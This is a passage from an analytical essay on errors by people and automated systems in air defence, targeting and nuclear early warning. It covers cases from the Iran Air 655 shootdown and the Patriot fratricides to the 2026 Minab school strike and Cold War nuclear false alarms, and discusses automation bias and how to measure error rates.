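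Blame can even be misleading. CNA cites an early analysis by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak (2015), which found that self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules but didn't anticipate bad driving by others. Those prototypes are weak evidence about today's cars, but someone choosing between two cars would care about crashes as well as fault. Lewis likewise wants states to compare autonomous weapons with other weapons by their rates of inadvertent engagements.

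A hypothetical example shows why rates for the separate parts aren't enough. Two batteries each observe 1,000 harmless tracks:

- Battery A's software wrongly flags 10 of them. The operators are rushed and reject only one, so the battery fires at nine.
- Battery B's software wrongly flags 30. The operators have a clearer display and more time, and they reject 24, so the battery fires at six.

Battery A has the better software, but Battery B is safer for harmless aircraft, and it is the better design if it stops as many missiles. The operators might be equally skilled in both. We can't predict the result by testing people and software separately, because people behave differently when a machine helps them. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) describes experiments in which people with a machine's help did better than unaided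 people when the machine was right and worse when it was wrong.

We can also learn which changes would help without deciding who was at fault. Engineers could give Battery A the clearer display, keep everything else the same and count the errors again. The difference would show what the display contributes in that battery, although it might contribute less with another crew. A court couldn't use the test alone to decide whom to punish, because that depends on what each person knew and had a duty to do.

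The hardest part is deciding what to count as part of the system. An officer choosing between manual and automatic mode tonight can treat the software, the crew and the route data as fixed, and needs to know only how the two modes perform with them. A government deciding whether to buy the battery also has to consider how reliably people will update the route data over the next 20 years.

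## Missiles fired at the wrong target

Comparing whole systems requires a record of their errors, and most of the public record consists of disasters that led to an official inquiry. For each disaster, it helps to know what the sensors showed, what the crew believed, what mode the system was in, how long people had to decide, and who could have stopped the shot. Some crews misread good data, and others trusted an incorrect label. In the deadliest recent American case, a planned strike on a building, people had years to notice the mistake.

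### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air-defence system, then the US Navy's most advanced, recorded radar data and many of the operators' actions on tape. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the tapes with the crew's testimony.

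The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats that morning. It had followed them into Iranian territorial waters against standing orders, according to the Navy historian Cox in *The Fog of War* (2018). When one of the ship's guns jammed, the crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell around the combat information centre, the dark room from which they ran the battle. Meanwhile, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

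The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. The airliner transmitted a civilian IFF code throughout its flight, and the ship's main computer never recorded any other code for it. But the officer in charge of identification was using a separate IFF unit, which queried aircraft at a fixed distance and didn't follow them as they moved. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew away, the unit kept querying the area around the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day helped signals travel further. The reply matched a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, so the officer announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

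A sailor checked the airline timetable but, according to Cox, found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable used another time zone and the flight was late.

The second mistake concerned altitude. The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, but once it was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer repeatedly told the command team that it was descending. Several others also remembered a descent.

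| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's data | Altitude an operator remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories may have formed after the event. Fogarty traced one sailor's figure of 7,800 feet to the falling wreckage, which passed that height 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

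The reports of a descent have several possible explanations. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer reported one because he was already sure he was watching an F-14 attack, which is the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin mentions. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out the shrinking distance and others might have taken it for altitude. Cox blames a reused track number. The airliner was track 4474 until the ship's computer merged its track with one from another ship, USS Sides, and it became 4131. The computer then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards a carrier. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, he was given accurate information about the American jet instead of the airliner.

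Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but he found only that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which doesn't settle whether somebody asked about the old number, 4474. His timeline shows that about two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, although its real speed was about 380. This gives Cox's explanation some support, though there may be others.

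Rogers turned a key to launch two missiles; Aegis didn't fire them by itself. He turned the key about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat from the air. During that time his attention was mostly on the gunboats, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

Several people could have stopped Rogers. His main adviser on air defence relied on spoken reports, although the console in front of him showed the aircraft climbing. Another officer saw the aircraft rising, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. The admiral in command of the task force approved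 the engagement on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data to check what the Vincennes told him. The ship broadcast warnings on distress frequencies, but the airliner's pilot probably wasn't listening to those frequencies during a busy climb, and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had heard, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

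Supporters of automation can fairly cite that last opinion. But as Crowe pointed out, Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. It also could not show altitude on the large screen. A climb and a civilian code were good evidence of an airliner but not proof, because American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft transmit civilian codes and follow civil air routes. An automated system would have spared Flight 655 if it had been programmed to spare climbing aircraft with civilian codes, but would have destroyed it if programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles. The crew's equipment also contributed to the false identification, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the IFF unit follow the selected track.

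### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data held in the ship's main computer. On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the battery's computer misidentified the aircraft. The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, and both crew members died.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence because the battery's own radar would have been the obvious target. The Tornado's track was real, but it fitted the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles as the aircraft began its descent to the base. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, these criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation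 missiles from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought that they should have covered only missiles that Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot battery sent an IFF query to the Tornado and got no reply, which the battery's crew took as further evidence of a missile. The board suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF set, which appeared to the aircrew to be working normally, according to FlightGlobal (2004).

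The UK Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its headquarters, not that the computer fired without a crew. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was on its own because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. Nobody with a wider view of the airspace could tell the newly trained operators that a friendly aircraft was coming in to land. The ministry also lists the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, the crew's training and the IFF procedures.

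According to The Cove, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the false classification. The board thought that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. However, a crew that waits to see whether a real anti-radiation missile changes course may be killed by it, so their doctrine told them to fire early.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring their launchers to "ready", intending them to prepare but not fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so as soon as the launchers were ready it launched interceptors, which hit White's aircraft.

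On this account, nobody decided to fire at the moment of launch, and the officer who gave the order didn't realise it would cause a launch. A display that made the mode obvious might have helped, as might a rule that someone must confirm the mode before readying a launcher. Better aircraft recognition wouldn't have helped, since the crew weren't looking at an aircraft.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

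On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence units were expecting retaliation.

Most of what we know about the decision comes from Iran's civil aviation authority, which published its final report in March 2021. By its account, the crew of a Tor mobile missile launcher had not realigned the vehicle with north after moving it, so every object on the display appeared more than 100 degrees away from its true direction. The airliner was climbing away from the international airport, but it seemed to the operator to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

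The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through. Although his orders required him to wait for permission, he fired without it, then fired again about half a minute later while the target was still on his screen. An Iranian general said the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

This account warrants caution because Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and because focusing on a single crew draws attention away from the officials who kept the airspace open that night. In 2021, a Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it held Iran's authorities responsible for failing to protect civil flights.

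Even if the launcher was misaligned, that can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong bearing doesn't change an object's speed or the fact that it is climbing, and cruise missiles generally fly low and level. As on the Vincennes, the operator had evidence in front of him that didn't fit what he believed. Officials who could have grounded civil flights hours earlier were best placed to prevent the disaster, because they had more than ten seconds to decide.

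### USS Gettysburg and the two Super Hornets

The US Navy made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the modernised Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 Super Hornet. The cruiser was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. The carrier's group had just carried out its first strike on Houthi targets, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. The carrier's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

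Shortly before 2 a.m., an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets was approaching the carrier to land. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook it for a Houthi cruise missile and fired at it. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, the jet's two aviators saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and both survived.

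A second Super Hornet was about a minute behind the first. Its crew watched the first jet explode and then saw another missile heading toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners to outrun it, while one of the two crew members kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

The cruiser's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes showing stale information and sometimes failing to match a reply to the right track. The data link through which American ships and aircraft share their positions had also dropped out repeatedly in the hours and days before. Crew members had not reported these failures properly up the chain of command, and those on watch didn't know that the IFF system wasn't working. An operator who doesn't know that IFF is down may take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy instead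 of disregarding it.

Other safeguards were weak. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and its officers had not helped plan that night's strike.

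The investigators found that crew members either ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire, and that there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at. The Navy summary refers to a "lack of forceful backup", meaning nobody challenged the decision firmly enough.

The investigators held the captain responsible. They found that his decision to shoot "was wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and that it was "neither responsible nor prudent". They also accepted that he had lost track of the situation, that his team couldn't help him recover it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. The Navy replaced Captain Justin Hodges just over a month after the incident, though its published report leaves out his name and any punishments.

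In 1988 Fogarty judged Rogers by what his crew had told him and concluded that he had acted prudently. The Gettysburg investigators judged that ship's captain by everything he could have known. Rogers would have fared much worse under their standard, since accurate altitude data were available a few feet from his chair, and the Gettysburg's captain might have fared better under Fogarty's. Whether an inquiry blames the commander therefore depends partly on the standard its investigators apply, and a tally of official verdicts on "human error" would mix different standards.

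A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy said it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident. Other crews had presumably been using the same faulty equipment without shooting down a friendly aircraft. They may have been more careful or trained together for longer, or perhaps no friendly jet had flown towards them during an attack.

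### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The missiles reached the places that American planners had chosen, but the target list contained an error that was years old.

The number of deaths is uncertain:

- More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation.
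- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.
- Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, puts the toll at 165 or more.
- The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* says at least 175.
- Iranian officials have given figures from 168 to 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, which quotes an Iranian-American journalist as saying that nobody independent had confirmed them.

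The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. Between about 2013 and 2017, the Iranians walled it off from the base, opened separate entrances, painted the walls in bright colours and marked out a sports field. These changes were visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had a website. Officers at US Central Command took the coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, which still listed the building as part of the base.

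The Los Angeles Times reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database planners use for targeting. The organisation therefore had the right information for seven years without it reaching anyone who drew up a target list.

Many people could have caught the error later, since a proposed target normally passes through several stages of review. But the government wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left little time to examine each one. As Just Security points out, a legal review couldn't have revealed the mistake if it relied on the file's outdated classification of the site as a naval facility.

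Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have checked more than the file, since their work includes mapping the civilians around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to keep the team out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have flagged a problem.

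There may also have been a chance to limit the harm after the first missile hit. Bloomberg reports two missiles and Just Security three. Just Security says they landed in rapid succession, while other reports put about 40 minutes between two strikes. According to Just Security, the principal moved the surviving children into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second strike hit that room. Someone could have checked the results of the first strike before the second if they were 40 minutes apart, but probably not in time if the missiles were already on their way.

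The role of AI is in dispute. In early reports, officials said an AI system was unlikely to have caused the error. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, the targeting software described earlier. The staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why. Maven had also cut the time needed for work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault.

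These statements are compatible, because Maven may have worked exactly as designed while its users expected a check that it didn't perform. Just Security suggests that such a system could have "laundered" the old error by giving it an air of analytical confidence. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for signs that should disqualify it, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these have already caught some anomalies. Software can evidently do part of this checking, but apparently nobody had set it up to do so before February.

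Much of this comes from anonymous officials describing an unreleased report. Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March 2026, led by a general from outside Central Command. By June it was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of 21 September, the main report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon hadn't released it and the United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility.

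United Nations investigators concluded in mid-September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Just Security had earlier doubted that the facts then known would support a war-crimes prosecution, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge.

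### Three cases with less evidence

On 17 July 2014 a Buk surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in bringing the launcher, which came from Russia, to territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The judges thought the crew had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft. Investigators could not establish who was at the controls, so it is not known what the display showed or how long the crew looked at it.

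On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was flying to Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. An explosion damaged the aircraft, which crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded a few metres from the aircraft. As in the Iranian case, the authorities had let an airliner fly through airspace where air-defence crews were expecting an attack.

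In March 2026 friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Since three were lost, whoever fired seems not to have learned of the mistake in time to spare the others. The second Black Hawk over Iraq was lost the same way in 1994, and the second Super Hornet nearly was.

### Good data and bad labels

The table leaves out these three cases because too little is public about what the people who fired saw.

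| Case | What the data showed | What people believed | How the launch happened | Time to decide | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (290 dead) | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A descending F-14 | The captain turned a key | Under four minutes | The captain, his air-defence adviser, USS Sides |
| Tornado, 2003 (2 dead) | A real track with a false "missile" label and no IFF reply | An anti-radiation missile | The crew fired, cut off from headquarters | At most three minutes | The crew, or headquarters if there had been a link |
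| F/A-18, 2003 (1 dead) | A ballistic missile that didn't exist | A ballistic missile | Automatic mode, after an order to ready the launchers | Very little | Anyone who noticed the mode |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 (176 dead) | A climbing aircraft in the wrong direction | A cruise missile | The operator fired without permission | Ten seconds, by Iran's account | The operator, or officials who could have closed the airspace |
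| Super Hornets, 2024 (none dead) | Faulty IFF and data link | Anti-ship missiles | The captain decided | Unclear | The captain and his crew |
| Minab school, 2026 (150 to 180 dead) | A naval base in the database, a school in satellite images | A naval facility | A planned strike | Years to correct the data, minutes to build the list | Analysts, civilian-harm specialists, commanders |

These cases support both sides of the argument about machines. The Vincennes is the clearest case of people firing in error while their screens showed correct data. Flight 752 may be a partial example, since the aircraft's speed and climb should have raised doubts. Arkin's point that stress wouldn't distort a robot's perception applies well to both.

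In the two Patriot cases, by contrast, the computer misidentified the aircraft, and people either accepted the identification or had already set the system to act on it. Removing the crew wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because a fully automatic battery with the same criteria would have fired at least as quickly. Requiring someone to approve the launch would at least have delayed the shot at the F/A-18.

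The Minab strike doesn't fit either pattern neatly. An analyst had noticed the truth, but people had failed to correct an error in the database, and the software passed that error on to others who expected the software to do more. Connecting the analyst's notes to the database might have saved the school, whether a person or software drew up the target list.

### Why the list gives no error rate

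The table lists only errors, so counting its rows cannot show whether people or machines err more often. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of occasions on which an error could have happened.

The Vincennes investigation shows how much an error rate depends on the choice of denominator. In the month before the shootdown, US forces in the region issued 150 radio challenges, only two of them to commercial aircraft. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic control centre in the area in a single week that July, or about 7,600 a month at that pace. Shooting down one airliner in a month would be an error rate of about one in 7,600 flights, one in 150 challenges, or one in two challenges to airliners. The highest of these rates is several thousand times the lowest. All three are rough, and one event is far too few to estimate a rate from.

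The list also leaves out missed engagements. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. Fogarty names that attack as one of the influences on Rogers a year later.

Even among false engagements, the sample is badly skewed toward those that kill many civilians or destroy a country's own aircraft, because these lead to inquiries. If a battery fires at an object that doesn't exist and the missile falls in the desert, there may be no public report. We know so much about the missile that missed the second Super Hornet largely because another missile had just destroyed the first jet.

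Most of the weapons in these cases needed a person to fire them, as most weapons still do, so people would be involved in most of the disasters even if they rarely made mistakes. For the same reason, the fact that few of these launches happened in automatic mode doesn't show that automatic mode is safe. To compare the modes, we would need to know how many hours each kind of system spent in each one, and how many friendly, civilian and hostile objects came within its range during those hours.

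## False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning is one of the few fields in which officials have published how many alarms their crews had to judge. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held 999 conferences about signals that might have been missiles heading for North America, and none of the signals was an attack. A wrong launch would be far worse than any error described so far, since nobody can call back a nuclear missile and the other side would probably fire back.

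### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles because sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. It lets a country use its land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them in their silos. But leaders must decide whether to launch based on sensor data alone.

They would have to do it quickly. A land-based Soviet missile would have reached the United States in 25 to 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in 9 to 12, according to Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant. Much of that time goes on other steps:

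1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch.
2. Duty officers at several command posts confer about what the satellites have seen.
3. A ground radar picks up the missiles, between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch in Marsh's model.
4. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning centre in Colorado, tells the president how confident he is.
5. If the president orders a launch, crews need at least three minutes to decode, check and carry out the order.

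This leaves the president 17.5 to 20.5 minutes in a land-based attack. In a submarine attack, it leaves 2.5 minutes at best, and none if the radar is slow. Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic for the last step because of the shock a real order would cause, and that would use up the 2.5 minutes. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) also puts the most likely decision time in a submarine attack at practically zero, for both American and Russian leaders who wait for confirmation.

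They wait because satellites and radars make different mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor but not to a radar, which detects solid objects. Space debris may fool a radar but not an infrared sensor, because it has no burning motor. Marsh uses "launch on warning" only for a launch after one kind of sensor has reported an attack, and "launch under attack" for a launch after both kinds have. Launch under attack was American policy when she wrote.

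She estimated how much the second sensor helps. Serious false alarms had occurred about once a year, so a president who acted on only one kind of sensor might face a mistaken launch decision every year. For two separate false alarms to overlap long enough to cause a launch, the second would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so at one alarm a year this should happen about once every 19,467 years.

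That figure depends on the alarms being independent and on peacetime rules. A single fault that corrupted both streams of data would defeat the safeguard. A crisis might weaken it too. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence (quoted in Barrett et al.). In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. American forces were on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At one serious false alarm a year, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 8%.

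### Test data on live screens

American officers had three levels of conference for judging an alarm. Duty officers held the first, a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and started precautions such as preparing aircraft to escape. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Nobody had called one as of October 1980, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

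On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow got into the live display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure couldn't be reproduced.

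According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the officers checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. NORAD staff later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. Even so, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. The alarm reached only the second level of conference.

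In an earlier test, an operator's error led the satellite ground station in Australia to transmit test data as live data, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. The memo's "good news" was that test procedures ruled out any false alert. NORAD had asked for a separate computer to run tests on, but had been refused the money.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, privately agreed, writing that such alerts weren't rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Their concern went beyond whether Americans would believe a false alarm, because Soviet officers might have seen American aircraft taking off and treated that as a warning of an attack.

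### The chip that wrote twos

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The staff called NORAD, where nobody had seen any missiles. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A little later, screens at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines.

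Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The satellites and radars, some of which fed the command posts directly, had detected nothing. The numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack. And different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The cause was a failed 46-cent chip in equipment that formatted NORAD's messages for transmission. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

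The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as was standard procedure for such a conference, and took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed that the alarm was false.

Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. Bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had modified the computer program to recognise a repeat of the error, but it didn't do so immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter. The memo also reports that the same component had failed for six seconds on 28 May.

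Officials then made three changes that did not require anyone to have better judgement. They changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning, and gave NORAD a display of outgoing messages. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer also had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

The senators concluded that the country hadn't been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the false data correctly. That seems fair, but they also noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if false data had preceded it. An officer who had just spent an hour looking for a faulty chip might well mistake the first real missiles for another false alarm.

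A well-known story comes from either this alarm or the previous one. William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at about 3 a.m. with news of an attack. In a second call he said that 2,200 missiles were on the way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative date it to June 1980. June seems more likely, because that month's alarm began at about the right hour and the reported numbers, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives as 220 and then 2,200, fit a chip that turned zeros into twos. If so, officers at the command posts had doubts within minutes, but the president's adviser was still preparing to recommend retaliation.

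### Petrov and the sunlit clouds

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more.

The Soviet satellites monitored the edge of the Earth, where a rocket's flame would show against the darkness of space, while American satellites viewed the whole planet from above. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the Soviet method should have reduced false alarms from natural sources. That night, however, sunlight reflected from high clouds reached the sensors at an angle the designers hadn't allowed for.

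Petrov reported that the alarm was false, though he later said he hadn't been certain. He explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he didn't trust the system, which he knew was new. Ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches, but they couldn't have seen missiles from America that early.

It is hard to say how close this alarm came to causing a launch. In an interview quoted by the AI Incident Database, Blair, who had the political climate in mind, called it the closest the country had come to accidental nuclear war. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year. Barrett and colleagues rank the alarm lower, as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that went no further. They think several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone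 gave a launch order.

The evidence doesn't settle the question. Podvig (2025) writes in *False alarms and incidents* that documents about Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. We have memos from the same week for the American alarms, but the main source for Petrov's reasoning is his own account, which he gave years later.

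### A research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object that resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, meant to disrupt Russian radars and communications with a high-altitude explosion.

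The radar correctly detected a rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the people who needed it. The failure was in procedure rather than equipment, like the missing flight times that contributed to the loss of the two Black Hawks over Iraq.

The alarm escalated further than the other three. Barrett and colleagues consider it roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference, a level that American officers had never reached. Russia's system for passing launch orders was activated, and President Boris Yeltsin conferred with his commanders. Operators tracked the rocket until it was clear that it would not land in Russia, and Yeltsin gave no order to fire. Relations with the United States were fairly good at the time, and there was only one rocket. No one knows how the same people would have interpreted the launch during a crisis.

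### Counting the alarms

Marsh obtained NORAD's conference counts for seven years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
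| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Officers held the routine conferences for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, such as changes to a sensor's position. The total of 20,784 "false indications" of attack sometimes cited for 1977 to 1984 appears to be the sum of the routine column plus about 3,000 conferences for 1984, so it greatly overstates how often anyone had reason to fear an attack.

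The 999 conferences on possible threats are a better denominator. About one in 170 led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. The number of possible-threat conferences rose sixfold in six years, but Marsh attributes this to factors unrelated to reliability: the sensors became more sensitive, the Soviet Union tested more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff changed the criteria for calling a conference.

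Even the six most serious cases were of different kinds. Hart and Goldwater describe the four from 1979 and 1980:

- In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. Odom, who took that call too, told Brzezinski that it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).
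- In November 1979 test data reached the live screens.
- In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands launched four real missiles. The area that one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.
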